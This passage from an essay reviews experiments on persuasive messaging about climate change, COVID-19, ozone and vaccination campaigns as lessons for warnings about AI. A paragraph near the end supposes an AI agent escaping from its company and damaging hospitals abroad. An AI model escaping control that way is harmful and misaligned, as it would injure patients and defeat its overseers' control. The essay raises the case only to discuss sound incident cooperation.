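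People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral community, were more willing to act on climate change. For example, they were more likely to say they would vote for environmentalist politicians or to pledge part of a possible $150 prize to an environmental group. These expectations predicted action about as well as thinking that climate change was important. They also predicted action among people who doubted that climate change was real. Expectations of reduced pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, were the weakest predictors.

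Bain and colleagues also found that the link between thinking climate change is important and being willing to act on it was weaker in poorer countries than in richer ones. A message that only stresses how serious the problem is may therefore achieve less in poorer countries. Similarly, several ministers at the New Delhi AI summit put development ahead of distant dangers.

However, Bain and colleagues did not show anyone a message. People who already support climate policy probably expect good things from it, so their support may cause the expectation rather than result from it. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested the effect of messages in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read that climate policy would reduce the risks of climate change, help the economy, strengthen communities or improve health.

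None of the alternative benefits worked reliably better than the usual argument about climate risk, either among all participants or among sceptics. In the first experiment, some alternatives seemed to lower support for policy among people who did not consider climate change serious, though this could have been chance.

Bernauer and McGrath think one more paragraph about climate makes little difference because participants arrive "pre-treated", meaning they have heard arguments about it for years and mostly pay attention to those that fit their views. Reframing should work better on people who know little about an issue or have no firm opinion. Bernauer and McGrath advised governments to keep talking mainly about climate risk, since switching to an unproven argument would use up time and public attention.

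Their experiments could have missed a small effect. Even with both experiments combined, only about 400 people read each text. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of around seven points, which is larger than the effect of most single messages.

### A month of advertising in two districts

Matthew Goldberg and his colleagues at Yale changed both the messenger and the message, and tested them outside a survey. For one month they showed online videos to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh, according to *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* from Scimex. The speakers included evangelical Christians and retired military officers, according to *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views on climate* from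 The Journalist's Resource.

The campaign targeted conservatives whose views on climate were in the middle of the range. It showed the videos as often as possible to those living in the test postcodes, Grist reported. Polling before and after the campaign covered 1,600 respondents and included a comparison group, so that the effect of a heat wave or a big news story would not be mistaken for an effect of the videos.

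The videos raised Republicans' belief that global warming is real and human-caused by several percentage points, and they also convinced some Democrats. Basis' *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* reports a seven-point increase among the targeted Republicans on one measure of belief. Basis is an advertising company, so it has an interest in such figures, but this one is consistent with the overall result.

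That is a large effect for advertising that people see in everyday life. In the American campaign tests discussed earlier, candidates' advertisements hardly changed votes outside the survey. But Goldberg's videos ran for a month and targeted people without strong views on the subject. Beliefs about the climate are also easier to change than votes. The researchers warned that changing people's beliefs does not always lead them to support a policy.

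The trial doesn't show which part of the campaign worked. The evangelical and military speakers may have won over people who would have ignored an environmentalist, or repeating the message may have worked regardless of who spoke. A follow-up trial could show half of the voters the same script read by an unknown scientist.

### Testing the best-known messages again

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated earlier experiments on three highly cited climate messaging strategies with 3,216 people, and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Feinberg was a co-author, so the criticism did not come only from outsiders.

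Six of the ten messages changed more than one of the attitudes measured, by between one and four percentage points. They worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, which counts against the idea that conservatives need a message of their own. The earlier tests look different in light of this result:

| American test | People | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer | 308 | The moral argument | Party-like gap in attitudes nearly closed |
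| Bernauer and McGrath | 1,664 | The promised benefit | No reliable effect |
| Goldberg's advertising trial | 1,600 | Speaker, argument and repetition | Several points among Republicans |
| Voelkel and colleagues | 13,544 | Ten well-known messages | One to four points for six of them |

If a good message's true effect is two or three points, an experiment the size of Bernauer and McGrath's will usually miss it. One with 100 people per group, like Feinberg and Willer's, will detect it only when chance exaggerates the effect, and journals prefer to publish such results. Sample size could explain much of the disagreement between the first two studies. By 2026, Americans had also had several more years to make up their minds about climate change, so the purity text may once have worked better than it would now.

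A message that raises support by three points in both parties can help a law pass, even though the gap between the parties stays as wide as before. But in McConnell's experiment, the phrase "Green New Deal" lowered support for a policy by 9.1 points, about twice as much as the best message raised it. The participants were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a campaigner might gain more by keeping a party label off a proposal than by rewriting the argument for it.

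Environmental agencies and charities encourage people to calculate their carbon footprint, an idea that the oil company BP first promoted. In a tournament of climate messages reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), telling people their footprint did not change what they did.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Campaigners can also correct a factual mistake instead of appealing to values. Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Some psychologists call a person's belief about the level of agreement a "gateway" belief. They expect someone who learns about the agreement to become more certain that the problem is real, then to worry more, and then to support action.

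The first step works well. In an American experiment with 6,301 people, a message about the consensus raised estimates of scientists' agreement by 16 percentage points. People in more conservative parts of the country changed their estimates the most.

In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of the whole chain with 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another group also read that 88% of them consider it a crisis. The effects became much smaller at each step:

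- Estimates of scientists' agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations. This means that the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68% of people who had not read the message.
- Belief in climate change and its human causes rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations.
- Worry rose by 0.05, which puts the average reader above only 52% of the comparison group.
- Support for public action did not rise directly.

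Adding the figure about a crisis made no difference. The messages worked better on people with right-wing views and on those who trusted climate scientists less, probably because their initial estimates were lower. Merkley and Stecula found the opposite, a backlash. The results may differ partly because no politician delivered these messages.

These experiments took place on a screen. For *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants instead read the message from a script to 158 American residents on their doorsteps. Beliefs shifted there too, but the sample is too small to give a precise estimate of how much.

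### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The largest comparison of climate messages covers 59,440 people in 63 countries. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked experts to propose ways of persuading people and tested 11 of them against a comparison group. The 258 researchers who took part collected the answers between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data.

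Each participant answered questions about beliefs, support for policies and willingness to share information about climate change. They could also have real trees planted by doing a dull task, picking out certain numbers on a screen. A different approach came first on each of the first three measures, and nothing improved the fourth:

| What researchers measured | What worked best | Increase |
|---|---|---|
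| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel close to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Frightening facts about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Planting trees through a tedious task | Nothing | None |

People shared the frightening message most widely, but it reduced tree planting, as did several others. Participants may have felt discouraged, or they may have been tired by the time they reached the task. Reading and sharing a message takes a few seconds, while a campaign usually needs people to do something harder, so sharing alone is a weak test of a message.

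The tournament included messages based on conservative moral values and on the scientific consensus, but neither came first on any measure. Letter-writing may have done well on policy because it makes people come up with their own reasons. It partly resembles Yoshua Bengio's appeal to parents at the Security Council, although he gave a speech and did not ask the ambassadors to write to their children.

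Most of the effects were limited to people who were not already climate sceptics. This may still be consistent with Voelkel's finding that Republicans and Democrats responded alike, because conservatives are not necessarily sceptics, especially outside the United States. Michael Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues looked at ideology separately, using answers from 51,224 of the participants in 60 countries. Three approaches increased both belief and policy support among liberals and conservatives. Two were letters, one to a future generation and one from the participant's future self. The third gave examples of successful collective action.

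Liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but conservatives did about as much of the tree-planting task as liberals. Perhaps planting a tree feels less partisan than agreeing to a carbon tax. Campaigners could therefore sometimes ask people to act without first changing their beliefs.

Vlasceanu and colleagues provide a lot of evidence about which messages work on average across the world, but very little about which one is best in a single country such as Kenya or Peru. Their results for one country are therefore a poor guide to choosing a message there. With 12 groups in each of 63 countries, only about 79 people on average saw each message in each country. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on a message's effect in one country would be about 16 points, many times larger than the effects themselves.

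### Underestimating other people's support

People may also hold back because they think they're in the minority. Peter Andre and colleagues tested this with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, through the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country they thought would do the same.

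Worldwide, 69% said they would give the money, but people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. And 89% wanted their government to do more. Andre and colleagues, who published these results in 2024, think many people will contribute only if they expect others to. If so, telling people the real figure could increase support without changing anyone's mind about climate science.

The 43% guess might be more accurate than it seems, because respondents may have been thinking about how many people would really pay. People who promise an interviewer 1% of their income don't have to pay it, and some will say yes to seem generous. In the AI petition experiment, far more people said they would sign than signed. The 63-country tournament also included a message that corrected people's guesses about public opinion, and it did not come first on any measure.

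### Ozone depletion

Another warning about invisible gases reached both American parties and eventually almost every government. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences largely agreed in 1976, and in 1978 the United States banned most CFCs in spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987.

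The warning about the ozone layer was much easier to understand than the one about climate change. Newspapers wrote about a "hole" in a protective shield, which anyone could picture. The harm was also personal, because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from nearly everything people do, and the effects of climate change arrive as slightly worse versions of familiar weather.

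The image of the ozone hole probably mattered less to the Montreal Protocol than people now assume. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had set the Antarctic ozone losses aside because scientists had not yet proved what was causing them. The hole did more to build support for the stricter limits that followed.

An affordable solution was also available, which helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest of them, had resisted regulation for years but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Consumers had to buy a different spray can or refrigerator but could otherwise live as before. Some companies and officials tried to cast doubt on the science, but no party as a whole ever backed them. Ronald Reagan's administration helped to negotiate the treaty, and the Senate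 approved it by 83 votes to none.

So the quality of the message may have had little to do with why the parties didn't divide over ozone. Republican leaders gave their voters no cue to reject the science, and the low cost of substitutes gave them little reason to. We can't separate these two causes in a single case, but both were missing when the parties began to argue about fossil fuels.

The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they expected refrigerators to become more expensive just as their people were starting to buy them. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the next year, and India the year after.

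## COVID-19: party leaders, disease names and message experiments

Researchers could test COVID-19 warnings while people were still making up their minds, whereas most climate experiments reached people who had heard about the subject for years. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and by spring 2020 governments almost everywhere were asking people to stay at home. In more than 80 countries, psychologists tested how to word such requests. In the United States, researchers also tested who should make them, and what happened when people named the disease after China.

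### Asking or ordering

Governments worded their advice very differently. New Zealand told people that washing and drying their hands kills the virus. Oregon used the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone", and a British campaign warned "don't let a coffee cost a life". New Zealand had far fewer deaths, but it is a group of islands that closed its borders early, so we can't tell from comparing countries what effect the wording had.

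Legate and colleagues (2022), in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested two styles of message online on 25,718 people in 89 countries between April and September 2020. About a third read a short article that acknowledged how hard it is to keep away from other people, explained why distancing works and left readers some choice in how to do it. Another third read the same information with words like "must" and "should" and an appeal to shame, and the rest read no message.

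| Average answer | Choice | Pressure | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to keep a distance next week (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.54 | 5.60 |
| Weeks, out of 24, they would avoid restaurants, friends and so on | 17.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Feels defiant about the advice (1–7) | 2.54 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Would follow it out of guilt or fear of disapproval (1–7) | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.34 |

Neither article changed what people intended to do. Those who read the choice article felt slightly less defiant, by a quarter of a point. The pressuring article did not make people more defiant than reading nothing did. It made them more likely to cite guilt and disapproval as their reasons, but readers of the choice article cited them nearly as often.

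Tone may matter more when a subject is new. Among 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's first restrictions, the pressuring article raised defiance by 0.4 points compared with no article and by 0.7 compared with the choice article. Intentions still didn't differ between the groups. Legate and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is plausible, though, because people who took part later had already seen many messages about social distancing, and one more probably had little effect on their annoyance.

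A message can come from an official source without seeming controlling. *Effectiveness of communications in enhancing adherence to public health behavioural interventions*, a review of research on COVID-19, cites a survey in which people who found the messages controlling spent less time at home. In three other comparisons, people followed the rules more closely when they had heard them from official sources or knew that the law required them. These are correlations, and someone who resents staying at home may find any message controlling.

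### Losses or gains

Dorison and colleagues (*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits*, 2022) tested a smaller change of wording on 15,929 people in 84 countries and 48 languages. Everyone read the same four pieces of advice: stay at home, avoid non-essential shops, wear a mask and isolate after exposure. Half read that they had much to gain and could protect themselves and others by following the advice. The other half read that they had much to lose and could endanger themselves and others by ignoring it.

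Intentions were again almost the same after the two messages, only 0.03 points higher on a seven-point scale after the message about losses than after the message about gains. Support for government measures against the virus was 0.04 points higher. Both differences could be chance. But anxiety was clearly higher after the message about losses, at 2.58 on a five-point scale compared with 2.30. This gap was similar across countries, in three versions of the wording and in all 162 ways the researchers analysed the data. It was also larger than the gap in anxiety between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who hadn't.

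The experiment had no neutral message, so it doesn't show whether talk of losses frightened people or talk of gains reassured them. Readers who felt more anxious were not more willing to act. The frightening message in the 63-country climate tournament didn't get more trees planted either.

The two experiments are not fully independent, because they belonged to the same project and many people took part in both, one after the other. In both, most participants already intended to do nearly everything the messages asked. In the experiment on losses and gains, the average intention was 6.47 out of 7, which left almost no room for improvement. Many participants were volunteers found through universities and social media, and few of them resisted the rules. The results therefore show a lot about how wording affects people who already agree, but little about how it affects people who refuse.

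### Republican and Democratic messengers

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about COVID-19 at first. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By the autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, and support among Democrats was higher. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had received a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the review *Vaccine communication*, signals from political leaders and how the media presented the subject widened the divide, until getting vaccinated could show which political side a person was on. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* reports that party now predicts whether an American is vaccinated against COVID-19 better than education, race or health insurance does.

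If party cues helped to cause the divide, as they did with climate change, cues from people's own party leaders might reduce it. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement from Republican leaders, one from Democratic leaders, or a neutral message. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral message, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic one. Those who saw the Democratic endorsement were also less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated.

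The effect seemed to come from what people thought their party wanted. Republicans who saw an endorsement from their own leaders were more likely to believe that Republican politicians would want them vaccinated. But the experiment measured intentions, not vaccinations, so it doesn't show that 5.7% more Republicans would have had the injection. People who say they will probably get the vaccine still have to make an appointment, take time off work and perhaps explain themselves to friends who refused it.

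Other tests of Donald Trump as a messenger gave mixed results. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reported a trial with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say "yes" rather than "no" to getting it. This figure is relative, so it can be large even when few people say yes. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from April 2021, found only weak evidence that Trump's endorsement worked, and the endorsement was not clearly better than every alternative.

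The largest set of American experiments gives more reason for caution. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, combined ten experiments from 2020 to 2022 with 85,191 respondents. They started with endorsements and moved on to other messages when the endorsements went badly. These are some of their results:

| Message | When, and who saw it | Average effect | Difference between the parties |
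|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020, all adults | −9 points | Democrats less willing, strong Republicans more |
| Anthony Fauci endorses it | October 2020, all adults | +5.5 points | None found |
| Joe Biden endorses it | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −10 points | Unclear |
| Barack Obama endorses it | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −11 points | Unclear |
| The national health agency recommends a mask rule | June 2021, all adults | +6 points | None found |
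| Facts about boosters and a winter surge | Autumn 2022, vaccinated adults without a booster | +8 points | None found |

When Trump endorsed the vaccine together with Fauci, then the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, the harm done by Trump's name disappeared. By the following spring, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped either, though by then the researchers were surveying only unvaccinated people. These people had refused or put off a vaccine that most of their neighbours were queuing for, and any famous supporter may have made them more suspicious. The researchers were surprised that even Democrats in this group seemed no more willing to get vaccinated after hearing from Obama or Biden.

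Facts and official advice moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction and by similar amounts, when they moved anyone at all. This agrees with the climate experiments in which the best-known messages worked about equally well on both parties. However, two of the five information experiments had samples too small to rule out a ten-point difference between the parties. The mask result also needs qualifying, because the agency's advice in June 2021 was that vaccinated people could stop wearing masks indoors. In September, when the agency told everyone to wear them again, citing its recommendation added only 1.5 points.

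### A test with real vaccinations

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these studies that counted vaccinations. The researchers made a 27-second advertisement from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They were testing the idea that a speaker is most persuasive when he says what his audience doesn't expect from his side. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 to show the advertisement on YouTube in 1,014 American counties, chosen at random from places where vaccination lagged, and it reached about six million people.

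On average, vaccinations rose by about 103 more in counties where the advertisement ran than in the comparison counties. Over all the counties, that is 104,036 additional people vaccinated, at a cost of about $1 each. For comparison, a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated spent $24 per additional vaccination.

But the estimate of 103 extra vaccinations per county has a margin of error of about 154, so the true figure could be anything from 52 fewer to 257 more. The evidence became weaker still when Larsen and colleagues gave larger counties more weight. The estimate is also surprisingly high, since it would mean that one in every 58 viewers got vaccinated because of the advertisement, although only 12% watched it to the end and many were already vaccinated. The American campaign advertisements discussed at the start had less than a hundredth of that effect on votes outside the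 survey. Some of the difference may be because viewers can get vaccinated without giving up their party. The true effect is more likely to have been positive but much smaller than 103.

The advertisement also seemed to work better in counties where Trump had received a smaller share of the vote. His strongest supporters may have been the hardest to persuade, even for him. Some of them booed at rallies that summer when he recommended the vaccine.

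### Why diseases no longer get the names of places

On 8 May 2015 the World Health Organization asked scientists, governments and journalists to stop naming new diseases after places, people, animals, foods, cultures or occupations. These rules would exclude "Spanish flu", "swine flu" and "legionnaires' disease", as well as names with words that cause undue fear, such as "fatal" and "unknown". A good name describes the symptoms, indicates who gets the disease or how severe it is, and includes the virus or bacterium if scientists know it.

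In the WHO (2015) announcement, assistant director-general Keiji Fukuda said that some disease names had provoked a backlash against religious or ethnic groups, created unjustified barriers to travel and trade, and led to the needless slaughter of animals. In 2009, for example, Egypt ordered all of its roughly 300,000 pigs killed because of "swine flu", although people were catching it from each other. Most of the pigs' owners belonged to the country's Christian minority.

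The rules cover only new diseases, because an established name is hard to change, so WHO wanted whoever first reports a disease to give it a suitable name. This didn't work in 2020, when journalists had used "Wuhan virus" for weeks before WHO announced the name COVID-19 on 11 February.

### Experiments on "Chinese virus"

Trump began saying "Chinese virus" in public in March 2020. Critics feared the phrase would turn people against anyone who looked Chinese. The evidence that it did is less clear than either side usually admits.

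Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb (2020), in *COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?*, gave people an article about the pandemic that used one of these names, chosen at random, and then asked how warmly they felt about Chinese people. "Wuhan Virus" made no difference in April 2020 among 504 people in the United States, Canada and India, and neither place name made a difference in August among 412 people in the United States and India. Conservatives and liberals reacted alike. The researchers had expected the place names to increase prejudice.

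Masters-Waage and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the importance given to disease names may be inflated. In August the "China Virus" group scored 0.16 points higher on prejudice than the "COVID-19" group, on a scale about three and a half points long, with a margin of error of 0.21. The difference could easily be due to chance, but an effect of that size could also be real. The articles also used the name neutrally. As the researchers acknowledge, a politician who says "China virus" to blame someone may have a different effect, and they did not ask Chinese people how it felt to hear it.

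Grabmeier's *The real-world effects of calling the COVID-19 virus the "Chinese virus"*, written for Ohio State University, describes another experiment, from spring 2020, in which 614 American adults read a made-up news story that used either "COVID-19 virus" or "Chinese virus". Those who read "Chinese virus" did blame China more for the pandemic, but their earlier attitudes mattered far more than the name. Blaming China is also different from being prejudiced against Asian Americans.

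Saying more about China may do more harm than the virus's name alone. In an experiment with 1,451 American adults, messages that stressed the virus's connection with China made attitudes toward Asian Americans more negative. Messages about severe economic damage also increased hostility to foreigners, while messages about serious health risks did not. A warning can therefore frighten people without turning them against a particular group.

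The disease itself may cause some prejudice, whatever people call it. Kaushal, Lu and Huang (2022), in *Pandemic and prejudice*, found that reminding Americans of COVID-19 made them more prejudiced against East Asian colleagues, and also against Hispanic colleagues, whom nobody had blamed for the virus. A Dutch study, *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found no such change in attitudes to immigrants. She, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does COVID-19 threat increase xenophobia?*, point out that some people in China turned against those from Wuhan, although they shared a nationality and a language.

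### Hate crimes and bias tests

The studies that found the most alarming changes did not assign people to hear a particular disease name, so they can show only a correlation. According to *American prejudice during the COVID-19 pandemic*, police in 16 large American cities recorded 145% more hate crimes against Asian Americans in 2020 than in 2019, while hate crimes overall fell by 6%. By July 2020, 31% of Asian Americans said they had experienced racist slurs or jokes since the pandemic began.

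In *After "The China Virus" Went Viral*, Darling-Hammond, Michaels and colleagues (2020) analysed 339,063 results from an online test of whether people unconsciously see Asian Americans as less American than white Americans. This bias had declined steadily since 2007 but began to rise on 8 March 2020. Retweets of "Chinese virus" and similar terms jumped by 650% that day, and conservative news sites used such terms in many more articles the next day.

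The timing fits the idea that the words caused the bias. But in the same week the stock market crashed, WHO declared a pandemic and the first American schools closed, and any of these events could have made people more hostile. People also choose whether to take such a test, and different people may have chosen to take it once the news was about China.

The experiments and the observational studies could both be right. An average attitude can stay the same while a small number of people become violent, and a survey of a few hundred people would miss them. Hearing a president repeat a phrase for months is also different from reading it once. The experiments show that the name alone has at most a small effect on an ordinary reader. No study has separated the effect of months of repetition from that of the pandemic itself.

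### The dispute over where the virus came from

The argument about blame also affected scientists, who needed each other's data. In January 2020 a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen let a colleague in Sydney publish the virus's genetic sequence, and laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines within days. But the day after the sequence was published, the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

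In March a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump gave this accusation as a reason for saying "Chinese virus". In April his government cancelled a grant for joint American and Chinese research on bat coronaviruses because some of the money went to a Wuhan laboratory that he suspected of leaking the virus. Australia called for an independent inquiry the same month. China soon put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially for unrelated reasons.

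An international team of experts convened by WHO did not start work in Wuhan until January 2021. Chinese scientists showed the team summaries of the first cases but not the full patient records. Their joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the question needed more work. That July, WHO proposed auditing laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

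In early 2023, Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from a Wuhan market to an international database. Foreign scientists found that some samples with traces of the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. After they contacted the Chinese team, the data became unavailable. In June 2025, WHO's advisers said that most of the evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not shared.

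By then, any record that could help scientists could also be used in a lawsuit. The American state of Missouri had sued China for damages in 2020, and in 2025 a court awarded it $24 billion. A government facing such lawsuits has little reason to open its files, even if it has nothing to hide. But accusations from abroad can't fully explain the lack of cooperation. Before any foreign leader had blamed China, the authorities had closed Zhang's laboratory and police had reprimanded a Wuhan doctor for warning his colleagues. In 2018, American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties had also begun to discourage joint research.

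The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could face the same problem. If an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and damaged hospitals in the other, the victims would need the company's records to stop it, but those records would also show who was at fault. It would help if the two governments agreed on what each must hand over before an incident, when neither knows whose company will be involved.

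### How far the comparison with AI goes

COVID-19 was much easier to see than loss of control over AI. Hospitals filled up, newspapers printed daily death counts, and many people knew someone who had fallen ill. Even so, Americans divided by party within about six months. Visible harm therefore doesn't stop party cues from affecting how people respond to a warning, and those cues may have even more influence when most people have never seen the danger.

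People could also act on COVID-19 requests themselves, by wearing a mask or staying at home, and this helped a little even if others didn't. An ordinary person can't slow down an AI company and can only support people who might, so the most relevant results for AI are those on support for government measures, where describing losses instead of gains made almost no difference. The race frame has no close equivalent in COVID-19 messages, because vaccination also protected the person who had it, whereas a country that restrains its AI companies may fear that it is only helping its rival.

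Governments had only weeks to persuade people to accept COVID-19 restrictions, which they presented as temporary. Rules for AI would have to last for years, through several elections. That gives campaigners more time to test their messages, but it also gives party leaders more time to take sides. The evidence on how party leaders influence opinion is almost entirely American. In other countries, people may follow someone other than a politician, as parents in the Nigerian state of Kano did when religious leaders told them to refuse a polio vaccine.

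## Vaccination campaigns: smallpox in the Cold War and polio in northern Nigeria

Experts agreed that smallpox and polio were dangerous, and they had a working vaccine against each, but both vaccination campaigns needed help from people who distrusted those promoting them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the plan to wipe out smallpox. In northern Nigeria, many parents suspected that the people offering polio vaccine wanted to sterilise their daughters.

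### A Soviet proposal in Minneapolis

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its most common form killed about a third of those who caught it. By the 1950s vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America, but it was still common in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's governing assembly, meeting in Minneapolis, to eradicate smallpox worldwide. No Soviet delegation had attended the assembly since WHO was founded ten years earlier.

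Zhdanov began by quoting an American, Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1806 to Edward Jenner, the English doctor who discovered the vaccine, that "future nations will know by history only that the loathsome small-pox has existed". *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) points out that in the official minutes, people will learn about "this disgusting smallpox disease only from ancient traditions". The quotation seems to have been translated into Russian and back into English.

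Zhdanov's other arguments were practical. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Air travel exposed other countries too, so all of them had to keep vaccinating. A worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating for ever. It was also feasible, according to Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov*, because the virus lives only in humans and a new freeze-dried vaccine was easy to transport. Moscow offered 25 million doses a year.

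Others had proposed eradicating smallpox before the Soviet Union did. WHO's office for the Americas voted in 1950 to start eradicating the disease in its region, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*. In 1953 WHO's Canadian director-general proposed a worldwide campaign, but the United States thought this too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had walked out of WHO, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*.

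Works in Progress credits Zhdanov's argument with winning a unanimous vote in 1958, but the delegates only asked for an estimate of what a campaign would need. The Americans showed little enthusiasm. The United States was paying for much of WHO's malaria campaign, in which the Soviet Union had no part, and Manela describes the smallpox proposal as a Soviet bid to take the lead. In 1959 the assembly called eradication urgent but set aside no special money for it. For several years the programme had one doctor in Geneva and four field staff for most of the tropics.

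### Why Washington joined

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. When an American health official asked colleagues which disease the United States should help eradicate, several chose smallpox. President Lyndon Johnson also needed a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, because the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. In May 1965, seven years after Zhdanov's speech, Johnson announced that the United States would work with others to end smallpox by 1975.

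Zhdanov's proposal was useful because it was already on WHO's agenda when American experts changed their minds and their president wanted an initiative to announce. His careful choice of quotation seems to have had little to do with this.

American officials also gave different reasons to different audiences. Abroad, they spoke of cooperation that would rise above the Cold War, while at home one of them argued that the "best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". Rivalry makes an agreement to slow down AI difficult, but it helped the smallpox campaign, because Americans who wanted to compete with Moscow could do so by funding what Moscow had proposed.

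### Soviet vaccine, American money

The campaign began in earnest in 1967, when smallpox still killed an estimated two million people a year. The Soviet Union donated nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses. The United States paid $25 million of the $98 million cost directly, and it was also the largest donor to WHO, which paid much of the rest. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the campaign from Geneva. More than 150,000 health workers took part, most of them in their own countries.

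Moscow had wanted a Russian to lead the smallpox eradication programme. When Henderson nervously asked the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, to continue the vaccine donations, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out and found him an honest scientist. Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme, and when some Soviet vaccine was poor, he handled it privately. According to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, Zhdanov invited Henderson to Moscow to discuss the problem after a steak dinner at Henderson's house.

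Henderson remembered only one failure in this cooperation. Field staff had encouraged each other with a line about the "final inch" of a job, from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and the final report's Soviet co-author insisted on leaving the line out. Manela found in the archives that the relationship was more fragile, but the campaign succeeded, and the last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977.

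The two countries could cooperate because smallpox threatened both, and because neither could easily use the campaign against the other. The Soviet Union did not weaken its army or industry by giving vaccine to India. Everyone could also tell when smallpox was gone, because nearly everyone who caught it developed symptoms and only people with symptoms spread it. Health workers could therefore search for cases until they found none.

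WHO took the credit for the success, which neither government would have given to the other. Top politicians paid little attention once they had approved the plan, so health officials could solve problems among themselves. These officials shared a profession, as did the Soviet and American physicians who campaigned against nuclear war.

Smallpox did have some military value, however. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he moved to the United States that the Soviet Union had secretly developed the virus as a weapon. Such a weapon would have become more dangerous as other countries stopped vaccinating. Soviet health officials could still have been sincere, but cooperation on vaccines did not show the Americans what Soviet weapons scientists were doing.

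### The boycott in Kano

The superpowers approved of smallpox vaccination and most people accepted it, but some villagers refused, and vaccinators occasionally used force. A study in Togo and Dahomey (now Benin) found that refusal had more to do with distrust of the government than with traditional beliefs, which health workers had at first blamed. People knew government officials from taxes and conscription.

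In 1988, WHO and its partners began a campaign to eradicate polio, a virus that can paralyse children for life. Worldwide cases fell from over 350,000 that year to just under 500 in 2001, according to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013). Nigeria was one of the few countries where the virus still spread, mainly in the poor and mostly Muslim north.

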